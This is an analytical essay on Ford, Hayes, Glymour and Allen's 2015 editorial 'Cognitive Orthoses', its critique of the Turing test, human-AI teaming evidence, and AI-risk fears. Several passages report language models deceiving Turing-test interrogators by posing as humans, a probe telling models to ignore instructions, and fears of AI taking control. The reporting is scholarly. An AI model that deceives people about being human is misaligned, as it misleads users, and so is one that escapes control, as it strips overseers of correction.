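# "Cognitive Orthoses: Toward Human-Centered AI" (Ford, Hayes, Glymour and Allen, 2015)

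## The article and its case against imitating humans

*Cognitive Orthoses: Toward Human-Centered AI* is an editorial by Kenneth Ford, Patrick Hayes, Clark Glymour and James Allen. It opened a special issue of AI Magazine, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in winter 2015 (vol. 36, no. 4, pages 5 to 8). The four authors argue that AI went wrong when it set out to imitate people, and that a principal goal of its practical work should be devices that extend human thinking the way eyeglasses extend sight. They call such a device a cognitive orthosis, meaning a system that corrects or amplifies a mental ability the user already has.

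The editorial introduces other people's articles, on subjects from rehabilitation robots to teaching search skills. It covers them briefly and contains no experiments. Most of the reasoning behind its case against imitating humans is in a paper that Hayes and Ford wrote twenty years earlier.

All four authors worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit that Ford and two colleagues founded in Pensacola in 1990. Ford was its chief executive, Allen its associate director, and Hayes and Glymour senior research scientists. Glymour was also a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, and Allen a professor of computer science at the University of Rochester. IHMC builds systems that extend what people can think, perceive and physically do, including powered exoskeletons for people with paraplegia. The authors were therefore recommending the kind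 of work their own institute did. They did not object to human-shaped machines as such, and in June 2015 an IHMC team took second place with a humanoid in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US defense agency's contest for disaster-response robots.

### The Turing test and the argument in outline

The editorial's main target is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered that question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. In his game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and each tries to persuade the judge that he or she is the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Most later readers dropped the gender element and had the judge decide which player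 is the machine. Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Ford and colleagues build their argument roughly as follows.

1. For centuries people who wanted to fly tried to copy birds. The Wright brothers got into the air by asking about lift, stability, thrust and the physics of turning.
2. AI began the same way, by copying the example at hand, and the Turing test made imitation of humans its traditional ambition. Researchers still judge their systems against human performance.
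3. In both fields this was a mistake that sent effort in the wrong direction.
4. The scientific goal of AI is wider than human psychology. It is a computational account of mental ability in general.
5. Applied AI should respect human goals and limitations, but it has no need to copy human mechanisms. A principal goal is to build cognitive orthoses, and the test of a good one is how well it fits its users.
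6. Computers will become people's amplifiers and teammates. The picture of them as rivals owes a good deal to the old ambition of making an artificial human.

The authors separate the science from the engineering. They call the science "android epistemology", also the title of a 1995 book that Ford, Glymour and Hayes edited. Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and android epistemology asks what any knower, biological or not, must be able to do. This research need not lead to useful products. In applied work, the authors call amplification "a principal goal" rather than the only one, so their position allows for other projects, such as automating a warehouse.

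The case is also narrower than its closing lines suggest. Ford and his colleagues argue against making AI resemble humans, but they say very little about autonomy. None of their objections applies to a program that trades shares for a month without instructions and doesn't resemble a human mind. In the last sentence they predict that computers will amplify people instead of "doing our thinking for us", but they offer no argument for this. The comparison with flight doesn't support the prediction, because a pilotless drone is just as unlike a bird as the Wrights' machine was.

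### The objections of 1995

Hayes and Ford made the longer case against the test in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, an invited 1995 conference paper. They wanted the test moved "from the textbooks to the history books", and had in mind Matt Ginsberg's textbook *Essentials of Artificial Intelligence* (1993), which defined AI as building a system that can reliably pass it. They admitted that hardly anyone was trying to pass the test, and thought a researcher who announced that as an immediate goal would probably not be taken seriously. But they argued that keeping it as the field's idea of success was harmful.

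Ford and colleagues first object that the Turing test's design breaks a rule psychology students learn early, which is never to run an experiment that succeeds by finding nothing. A machine passes when the judge detects no difference between it and a person. That could mean there is no difference to detect or that the judge asked dull questions, and the rules give no way to tell which because they don't specify how hard the judge should look.

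The result therefore depends heavily on the judge. Hayes and Ford illustrate this with the original version of the game and the linguist Robin Lakoff's finding that American women used a wider range of color words than men. A judge who knew Lakoff's work would probe for words like "crimson" and "scarlet", and a well-read male player would know to use them. Since researchers can always find another such difference, the game has no fixed standard of success. Judges' standards also change over time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, seemed quite human to some of its first users. By the time of the Loebner competition, a contest modeled on the Turing test in the early 1990s, judges identified many programs as soon as a reply reminded them of ELIZA. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing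 Test*, had already concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful result, though part of Shieber's complaint was that the technology was not ready.

Hayes and Ford also object that the test gives no credit for partial success. A man imitating a woman would almost always lose if he failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said, so a team that had turned a hopeless program into a fairly good one would learn nothing from the verdict. The philosopher Blay Whitby also calls the test all or nothing in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*. Hayes and Ford somewhat overstate the test's difficulty. They say Turing asked for a machine that succeeds 70% of the time in conversations of perhaps ten minutes, but his forecast required it to fool the judge only 30% of the time in five minutes.

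The test also requires deception. To win, a program must converse well, track the impression it is making, defend itself against suspicion and hide whatever it does better than a person. One Loebner Prize winner deliberately mistyped words, then backspaced to correct them at human speed. Hayes and Ford thought this clever but beside the point, and wrote that the test calls for "an artificial con artist".

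Hayes and Ford's objection about usefulness matters most for the later editorial. Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem, had sold well and worked well, but people called them "brittle" because they performed only in their intended domain. Nobody holds that against other machines. Hayes and Ford blamed the lingering influence of the Turing test, and said they looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for jobs like lawn mowing and tax preparation. Meanwhile, engineers were putting AI techniques into cameras, copiers and cars, often without calling the result AI. Hayes and Ford argued that computer programs are often valuable because of their inhuman qualities, and wrote, "A truly human-like program would be nearly useless." They also joked that there was no shortage of humans, and "Cognitive Orthoses" repeated the joke in 2015.

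A defender of Turing could answer that he never set this goal. Whitby holds that Turing offered a game, and that commentators turned it into an operational test of intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, similarly reads the 1950 paper as a description of how people come to judge that something is intelligent, while noting that Turing also used the word "test". Hayes and Ford themselves suspect that Turing, a gay man whom the British state prosecuted for homosexuality, chose a game about passing as a woman to make people think about what being human in a human society involves. If so, they write, AI need not reject his goal. These readings do little to weaken their case, which concerns how AI researchers interpreted the test.

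### What the comparison with flight supports

The comparison with flight is older than either paper. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes made it in *Computers Then and Now*, his Turing Award lecture of August 1967, published in January 1968. He was discussing how to design the mechanisms of factory machines that assemble parts. Wilkes (1967) doubted that artificial intelligence was the right approach, because animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles. He said that engineers who took inspiration from animals had usually gone wrong, and he gave flapping-wing aircraft as the clearest case. He expected assembly machines to look more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs.

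Hayes and Ford turned the comparison into an argument about goals. They grant that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, at least to find out which parts mattered. The beak, for example, might have been critical for stability. Otto Lilienthal's man-carrying gliders had wings and tails based on bird anatomy, and around 1900 the US patent office granted a patent for a flying suit with feathers. Progress came when engineers set functional goals and pursued them by any means available. The Wrights treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, pitch and yaw as separate problems and solved them one at a time, with box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Experimenters working with artificial flyers discovered the airfoil, the wing profile that produces lift, and only afterward could anyone recognize a gull's wing as an example of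 it.

This history supports the limited conclusion that resemblance is a poor measure of success when a better one exists. Engineers can still learn from nature. The Wrights were "fervent bird watchers", as Ford and colleagues say, and aeronautical engineers still study birds. But a flying machine can be judged by whether it stays up and goes where the pilot steers it. Thinking has no equally plain standard, which is why Turing used a comparison with people. Hayes and Ford propose judging each system by its own job instead of by a single standard, so translation software would be judged by its translations and tax software by its returns. This works for tools but less well for the scientific half of their program, because a general theory of mental ability needs a criterion for what counts as mental ability, and they concede that the meaning of "cognitive" will keep shifting.

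The 2015 editorial also fails to distinguish between using human performance as a benchmark for AI and using it as a model to imitate. Ford and colleagues complain that measuring AI against human performance is like faulting aircraft because they do not land in trees. This argument only counts against using human performance as a model. A hospital can compare a diagnostic program with its radiologists to find out which makes fewer mistakes, without asking the program to imitate them.

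Others reached a similar view of AI's goal without the comparison to birds. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, an article for Turing's centenary, French (2012) argued that the way forward was to build computers that interact with humans rather than imitate them.

### Language models as a test of the argument

In 1995 Hayes and Ford thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have since brought it within reach, and they learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. Rapaport describes such a system as repeatedly producing a reasonable continuation of the text so far, where "reasonable" means roughly what one would expect a person to write. This training therefore rewards likeness to human output. That is awkward for Hayes and Ford, because if imitation sends the field in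 the wrong direction, language modeling should have been a dead end.

Language models can also pass the test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants play the game in its usual form. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Some of the models received only a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test, should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave some background facts. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the AI system as the human at these rates:

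| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | All games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Guessing would give 50%. In a further 396 fifteen-minute games with a new group of 205 people, GPT-5 with the persona scored 59%, LLaMa with the persona scored 56% and ELIZA scored 17%.

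This experiment is better than the one Hayes and Ford criticized, and it answers some of their objections. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so the design could detect a difference when there was one. GPT-4.5 with its persona did significantly better than chance, which is a positive finding rather than a failure to find a difference. Averaging over many games also gives partial credit, with scores from 21% to 73%.

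Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is best understood as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a rule-based script from the 1960s that cannot match it at any practical task. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when given a persona that changed its manner but not its abilities. Scores also depended on the judges, and LLaMa with the persona scored twenty points higher among the online participants than among the undergraduates. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says that the models won by making the sort of mistakes a person would make, and Jones calls the test "a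 game about lying for the models", a description very close to the artificial con artist of 1995.

Whether the models have passed depends on who is questioning them. Rapaport points out that there is no single Turing test, only a family of Turing-like ones, and that an expert who probes aggressively may catch a system that convinces a layperson in friendly conversation. Jones and Bergen's results are consistent with this. The most accurate interrogators were those who typed nonsense or told the system to ignore its instructions. Those who reported knowing more about language models did no better, but Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts. Jones and Bergen also give the test a use that Hayes and Ford overlooked. It shows whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which matters to anyone worried about fraud, even if nobody should adopt it as a goal.

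The best reply available to Ford and his colleagues is that copying what people produce differs from copying how they produce it. A language model is fitted to human sentences but is not designed to reproduce the workings of a brain. This reply is also consistent with what Hayes and Ford wrote in 1995 about machine translation, where one camp used explicit representations of meaning and the other used statistics over large collections of text. They refused to take sides on principle: "If it works, or seems plausible, try it."

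This covers only part of the difficulty. The Turing test is a test of output, not mechanism. In Hayes and Ford's version for flight, a machine passes if an observer who can see only how it flies can't tell it from a bird. If copying output is harmless, much of their complaint against the test fails.

The reply is stronger when it distinguishes using imitation to train a system from making imitation the system's purpose. A system can be useful without passing the Turing test. People consult language models every day, even though GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt lost nearly two thirds of its games, and Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail simply by admitting to being an AI. Rapaport adds that whether a system passes has no bearing on the social and moral questions raised by taking its answers at face value.

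No version of the reply removes one difference between flight and language models. An airfoil would work even if birds had never existed, but language models, according to Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, are powerful because they presuppose human intelligence and extend structures already present in human thought and language. That fits the editorial's picture of machines as extensions of people rather well, but not the comparison with the Wright brothers. Hayes and Ford believed that flight progressed because people gave up imitating nature, and they expected the same of AI. Progress in language came instead from imitating human writing on a very large scale. Their advice about what AI should aim for has held up much better than their account of how the field would achieve it.

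## What makes a system a cognitive orthosis

Advice to build cognitive orthoses helps researchers only if they can tell an orthosis from other useful machines. Ford and colleagues make the distinction in a footnote, using two medical terms. An orthosis, such as a knee brace, works on an ability its user already has, while a prosthesis, such as a wooden leg, replaces a missing one.

The editorial's main example of an orthosis is eyeglasses, which fit the definition because they do nothing for someone who cannot see at all. But glasses only correct weak eyesight to an ordinary level. The "amplified intelligence" that the editorial promotes is mostly more like a telescope, which extends good eyesight far beyond that level.

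The other examples are harder to place. Writing stores information so that nobody has to remember it, which could count as either extending memory or replacing it, and Ford and his colleagues don't choose. "Cognitive Orthoses" credits the idea of a "memory orthosis" to the American engineer Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 imagined a desk that would hold all of a person's books and letters and bring up any of them on demand. Ford and his colleagues also hope for devices that restore thinking as well as enhance it in old age, when memory, verbal skill and abstract reasoning change and small strokes can do further damage. A program that reminds a slightly forgetful person to take pills is an orthosis, but it becomes a prosthesis if that person later loses the ability to form new memories. Under the footnote's definitions, a device's classification therefore depends on who is using it and when.

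Ford and his coauthors use "prosthesis" and "orthosis" inconsistently. They call the abacus an "arithmetical prosthesis", although most people who used one could already count and add. In a 2004 interview, Astrobiology Magazine's *Amplified Intelligence*, Ford described eyeglasses as "a kind of ocular prosthesis", but the 2015 editorial repeats the comparison almost word for word with "orthoses" instead. In the same issue, Kolodner's *Cognitive Prosthetics for Fostering Learning* (2015) uses "prosthetics" for technology that helps learners take on the kind of projects professionals do, which sounds like an orthosis going by the footnote.

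The distinction between an orthosis and a prosthesis matters because a device that replaces an ability may do the whole task itself. The editorial allows for such devices by including "functional substitutes" for human abilities among the field's aims.

### Fit between a device and its user

Ford and colleagues claim that how well a device fits its user determines performance more than any other specific characteristic. This claim comes from human-centered computing, which treats the person and the machine as one system to be designed and judged together. In the interview, Ford described the approach as fitting technology to people instead of people to technology. By this standard, a powerful machine is poor if its user can't work with it, just as a flawless lens is useless to someone who needs a different prescription.

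Ford's example of bad fit was the computer he was typing his answers on. He said he would be lost without it, but it knew almost nothing about humans, while he had to know a good deal about it and had adapted to its keyboard. He thought people stop noticing a device when it fits well.

The editorial distinguishes species fit, where one design suits nearly everybody, from individual fit, where the design has to allow for differences between people. A screen can use one refresh rate for all its viewers because human eyes are much alike in that respect, but corrective lenses have to suit each wearer's eyes.

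Two articles in the special issue show what individual fit involves. In *Human-Centered Design of Wearable Neuroprostheses and Exoskeletons*, Contreras-Vidal, Kilicarslan and colleagues (2015) describe a powered exoskeleton that people with paraplegia control through a brain-machine interface. The interface turns brain signals into commands and needs no surgery. They define human-centered design as reducing the mismatch between what the person and the machine can do, and they want patients to make the movements they intend with little effort and few errors. This requires the interface to read the patient's intentions correctly, and a stronger motor would not make up for misreading them.

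Mathan and Yeung (2015), in *Extending the Diagnostic Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence-Based Instructional Systems*, discuss software that tracks students as they solve problems in subjects such as calculus or programming, identifies where each one is having trouble, and adjusts its guidance. They want to add sensors that estimate a student's spare attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The system's fit to the student has to keep changing, because a student who could follow a long hint ten minutes ago may now be too tired for it. Unlike eyeglasses, which aren't expected to improve the wearer's eyes, a tutor has failed if the student still can't do calculus without it.

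The claim that fit matters most is hard to test as stated, because "Cognitive Orthoses" offers no way to measure fit apart from results. If "fits well" just means that the person and the device do well together, the claim is true by definition. It becomes informative only when someone measures fit separately, for instance by checking whether users know when to trust the device.

### Tools that do the expert's part

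In a 1997 column titled "Cognitive Prostheses", Ford and his colleagues had made the bolder claim that such tools give non-experts the abilities of experts. Ford and Hayes (1997) worked out a similar idea in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, using Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. They proposed seeing the contest as one between Kasparov and a person who was using Deep Blue to pick his moves. They found it remarkable how well that person did while knowing so little chess. They added that anyone could buy a program for less than a hundred dollars and play close to master level with it.

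Under the 2015 footnote, Deep Blue is not an orthosis because its operator had little chess ability to amplify. It could be a prosthesis. But if someone who pushes the pieces without choosing any moves counts as part of the system, then so does someone standing beside any automatic machine, and every such machine could be called a prosthesis. Ford and Hayes used a different test. They called Deep Blue a tool because it had no agenda of its own and no purpose beyond the one it was designed for. Their test concerns who sets the goal, while the footnote concerns who has the ability, so a machine can pass one and fail the other.

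The 1997 claim also depends on what "giving" someone an ability means. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, observe that AI now enables novices to produce expert-level work, so the claim has come true for output. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins doubted that tools amplify abilities at all. He argued that a tool turns the task into a different one, in a 1995 passage that McCarty (2019) shared with a discussion group for digital humanists in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*. A person with a calculator presses keys in the right order instead of multiplying, and is no better at multiplication than before. Human-centered computing can accept this, because it credits the improvement to the person and the tool together. But a person's ability alone and their ability with the tool can then change in opposite directions.

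### Collaborating with people or supplanting them

Sergei Nirenburg, a computer scientist who works on language, distinguishes the two terms differently. In *Cognitive Systems* (2017), he uses "prosthesis" for a system meant to supplant people and "orthosis" for one meant to collaborate with them. His distinction depends on how the work is organized rather than on whether the user has the ability.

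Nirenburg's example is machine translation. Google Translate counts as a prosthesis even when a person has to clean up the result, because it finishes its work before that person begins. An orthotic translator would work alongside a human one. It would offer its best translation where it had enough confidence to produce one, and prompt the human for input where it didn't. It would also point out ambiguous words and tangled sentences, and give options for each. If a text mentioned Charles Ryder and Sebastian Flyte in passing, it would point out the allusion to *Brideshead Revisited*. Over time it would learn how much of this help each translator wanted.

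This is a better account of teamwork than the footnote gives, but it is harder to put into practice. Nirenburg argues that such a system must understand people at a human level, including their language, their motives and some of their beliefs, and in 2017 nobody had built one. Nirenburg also proposed that the field judge its systems partly by whether they behave like humans, and agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a model that made recognizably human mistakes would be a triumph. Ford and Hayes had taken nearly the opposite view, writing that "the alien quality of a tool is critical".

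The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a device can have an accurate model of its user without resembling the user. Ford had complained that his computer knew nothing about people. An orthosis needs the knowledge of humans on Nirenburg's list, but nothing in the translation example requires it to share their weaknesses. The rejection of human likeness therefore holds only for some properties. A system that discusses a sentence with a translator still has to handle conversation much as a person would, which is part of what the Turing test measures.

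Language models have also made Nirenburg's distinction harder to apply, because the same model can collaborate with people or supplant them, depending on how the work is set up. Nirenburg expected systems that learn from large amounts of data to stay narrow and tend to supplant people, and thought that collaboration would require carefully stored knowledge. Language models learned from data, but a translator can now ask one to explain an allusion, list the readings of an ambiguous phrase or offer suggestions only when asked. The translator's employer can have the same model translate the whole book overnight.

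### One calculator, two users

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) bases a classification on this dependence. Guest defines AI very broadly, as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some human mental work, and sorts these relationships by their effect on human skill. Enhancement builds skill and is beneficial. Replacement leaves skill unchanged and is neutral. Displacement erodes skill, or stops it from forming, and is harmful.

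The same calculator affects users differently depending on what they already know. A child who can read numerals and press keys, but can't yet add, may use it to avoid ever learning, and Guest classes this mostly as displacement. An adult who has mastered arithmetic loses almost nothing by using it and saves time. Guest calls the adult's case likely enhancement in one passage and neutral replacement in another.

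Guest counts the abacus as enhancement, because it does nothing without a skilled user and practice with it improves mental arithmetic. The editorial instead calls it a prosthesis. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains David Krakauer's similar distinction between complementary tools, such as the abacus, and competitive tools, such as the calculator. Experienced users can calculate without an abacus by picturing its beads, but nobody can run a calculator's circuits in their head. Krakauer's distinction gives a practical test that the footnote lacks, which is to take the device away and see what the person can do.

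Guest then classifies three current uses of AI as displacement and as harmful: writing essays with a language model, making pictures with an image generator and turning to a chatbot for company. This is too quick, because if a calculator's effect depends on what its user can already do, a chatbot's should too. The claim that language models always remove skill needs evidence about particular uses, and some of the evidence goes against it.

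### Whether people with AI do better

The largest body of evidence on how well people and AI perform together comes from two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

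The results are in units of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
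| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In experiments, people do better with AI than without it, by a medium-sized margin, which supports the editorial's claim that computers can amplify people. But on average, and in many of the individual experiments, a person working with AI does worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

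Two tasks from one study described in the 2024 paper show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. Across the experiments in the 2024 paper, people using AI did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (an effect size of +0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

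These findings partly support the claim about fit. Knowing when to trust a device is a reasonable measure of fit, and the bird and review results suggest that it matters a great deal. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. But the strongest predictor of how much AI improved on a person working alone was whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with. The gains were larger when the AI was better, so a capable machine that fits its user imperfectly can still help more than a weaker one that fits well.

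Eyeglasses could not have been included in the comparison with the better of the two, because they can't see without a wearer and so have no score of their own. A person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone only when the machine can do the job without the person. From the negative result, we therefore learn little about devices that resemble eyeglasses and a good deal about systems like Deep Blue. As AI becomes able to do more tasks unaided, this comparison will apply to more of what its makers call amplification.

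In both analyses, results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages predict little about any one workplace. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a score for the AI alone. Its authors checked 30 papers at each stage of their automated process, which they regard as a sanity check. The findings about what helps a person and an AI work well together are correlations, and they were not all consistent. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger improvements over unaided people in the 2026 analysis. Neither analysis establishes what happens to people's skills over time.

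### Whether people keep their skills

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short 2026 review, Cash, Kelly and colleagues examine how cognitive offloading (handing mental work to something outside the head) affects skills. Their main argument is that people acquire and keep skills by practicing, so a tool that does the practicing will interfere with both learning and retaining them.

For learning, they rely on a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students studied a new mathematical concept. One group had no AI, and another had a tool that would solve the practice problems outright. Students with the tool did better than the group without AI on the practice questions, but worse on a later test taken without AI. A third group used an AI tutor that probed what they knew and filled in gaps instead of giving answers. This group did no worse on the final test than students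 without AI.

The third group matters most for the definition of an orthosis. Two tools for the same lesson had different effects, and students performed better with the harmful one while they had it. Anyone who judged only the performance of the whole system during practice, as human-centered computing recommends, would have missed the harm. The tutor's result is also evidence against Guest's blanket verdict, though it shows only that the tutor did no harm, not that it had a lasting benefit. In another experiment in the review, people who researched a topic with AI learned less than people who used Google, and their later advice to a friend was shorter and rated less helpful.

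The evidence that experts lose skills is weaker. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined how often doctors performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the doctors received an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months they had the tool for only some procedures, and in those without it the rate was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. But the study was observational, and because all the doctors received the tool, there was no comparison group to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. Cash and colleagues say only that the tool may have led to a decline in skill.

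A device can be worth using even if people lose a skill by relying on it. Guest notes that adults with calculators may forget long division and that society tolerates this. Eyeglass wearers are helpless without their glasses but mostly don't mind, because the glasses are nearly always there. Doctors, however, need to keep their skills, because they will do some procedures without the AI and someone has to notice when it is wrong. The eyeglasses comparison hides this problem because eyes don't need practice the way reading a scan does. The students who let AI solve their problems were more like people wearing a plaster cast, which supports a limb while its muscles waste.

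Cash and colleagues are more hopeful about basic abilities such as attention and working memory. Training programs have mostly failed to improve these abilities broadly, which suggests that the abilities may be equally hard to weaken. But schooling does seem to change them modestly, and the effect of years of offloading is still unknown, especially for people who begin in early childhood.

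## Whether the argument answers fears of dangerous AI

By 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both warned that AI might threaten humanity. Ford and colleagues thought such fears were misplaced, and they begin and end the editorial by saying why. They make four claims:

- People used to argue that AI was impossible. Now they argue that it is too dangerous, just as they once did with flight.
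- When machines run amok in fiction, the trouble is often that they are "too human", not too intelligent. The example is HAL, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
- Devices that amplify thinking are already here, but an artificial human is not near.
- Computers are becoming people's "amplifiers and teammates" and not their rivals.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a machine would try to take power only if it wanted power. Wanting power is a human trait, and a machine would have it only if somebody set out to copy humans. Engineers who build machines to amplify human thinking have no reason to include it.

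Hayes and Ford had said something close to this in a footnote in 1995. They wrote that people with these worries seem to assume that a superhuman intelligence would also have "superhuman political ambition" and be open to human moral temptation. They granted that building such a machine might be unwise, but pointed out that not even the Turing test requires it. In the same passage they looked forward to "superhumanly intelligent artifacts" that would amplify thinking as hydraulic power amplifies muscles. They therefore disagreed with people who fear AI about what a very capable machine would try to do.

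Ford repeated the case over several years, well before ChatGPT appeared. In an August 2015 interview with Silicon Republic, *Fears of AI run amok just like fears of first human flight*, he said that AI researchers were no longer trying to imitate human abilities. In March 2017, in Tulane University's *Amped up for artificial intelligence*, he said that some still were, and that IHMC was a reaction against them. In a later magazine interview, *ai: amplifying intelligence*, he called the warnings so weak as to be "semi-humorous". He said that nobody was trying to create "a stand-alone reasoning machine" with human traits like the ones in films, and that AI was really making everything "just a little bit smarter".

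Ford also gave talks about the parallel with flight. In *Robots & The Wright Brothers*, an announcement of one in May 2016, Stephenson quotes Ford as saying that his purpose "will not be to go into these arguments" about whether AI is possible or dangerous. He wanted to draw attention to the history instead, so much of his argument depends on whether the history is right.

### What people feared about flight

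Ford and colleagues say that even while the Wright brothers were demonstrating their planes, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences was arguing that they could not succeed. They don't name him. The best-known skeptic of those years, the astronomer Simon Newcomb, fits the description except that he was only ever vice president of the academy, though he led several other scientific societies, including the American Astronomical Society. The academy's president from 1901 to 1907 was the zoologist Alexander Agassiz.

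Newcomb's argument was serious. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine quadruples its wing area but multiplies its weight by eight, so a machine big enough to carry a person seemed to need a new metal or a new source of power. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight, he published a second argument, asking how an aircraft held up only by its speed could stop safely.

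The critics who called AI "impossible" and those who called it "too dangerous" were mostly different people. If the same people had made both complaints, the shift from one to the other would count against them, because they would seem to be looking for any objection that worked. But many who warned of danger had always thought that AI was possible. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" and added that it would need to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

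The shift from "can't" to "shouldn't" also doesn't show that the later fear is wrong. Ford and colleagues list vaccination, splitting the atom and gene manipulation as other fields where the same shift happened. Fears of vaccination were mostly unfounded. But in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. Anyone who had taken the shift as a sign of muddled thinking would have been badly wrong about nuclear weapons.

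The editorial's account of the 1920s is also hard to check. "Cognitive Orthoses" says that books called for an international ban on heavier-than-air flight and that lobbyists in many capitals pressed for laws against it, but it names no book, lobbyist or bill. The best-documented proposals were narrower. The historian Waqar Zaidi describes them in *Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization*, a 2011 article on plans for the international control of aviation between 1920 and 1945. The reformers mainly feared bombing. They worried that a country could turn its airliners into bombers, so many of them wanted an international body to run or supervise civil aviation too, and some wanted an international air force to keep the peace.

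Governments took these ideas seriously. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, France proposed making heavy bombers available to the League of Nations and placing civil air transport under international control. A British draft of 1933 aimed to abolish military aircraft if the conference could find a way to supervise civil ones. Germany walked out that October, and the negotiations produced no agreement.

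The reformers were partly right. In the late 1930s British planners expected bombing to kill as many as 600,000 people in the first two months of a war, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years. Allied bombing, however, killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan, including about 100,000 people in a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945.

A bomber is dangerous because it extends what its crew and their government can do, even though it has no ambitions and does not resemble a human being. This is a difficulty for the claim that computers will be amplifiers, because an AI system that helps its user think better will also help a user who is planning an attack, however well it fits that user.

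Civil aviation turned out much better because people kept worrying about crashes and worked to prevent them. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the industry had asked for, introduced federal licenses for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. Investigators learned to study each accident, and manufacturers changed their designs. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), put the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 13.7 million boardings for 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 for 1968 to 1977. The history of flight is a good argument against banning AI, but it gives little reason to oppose research and regulation to make AI safe.

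The comparison with aviation also has a limit. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because it leaves the rest of the world intact. People who fear losing control of AI think the worst failure might leave nobody able to correct it, and the history of aircraft provides no evidence about whether they are right.

### HAL's orders

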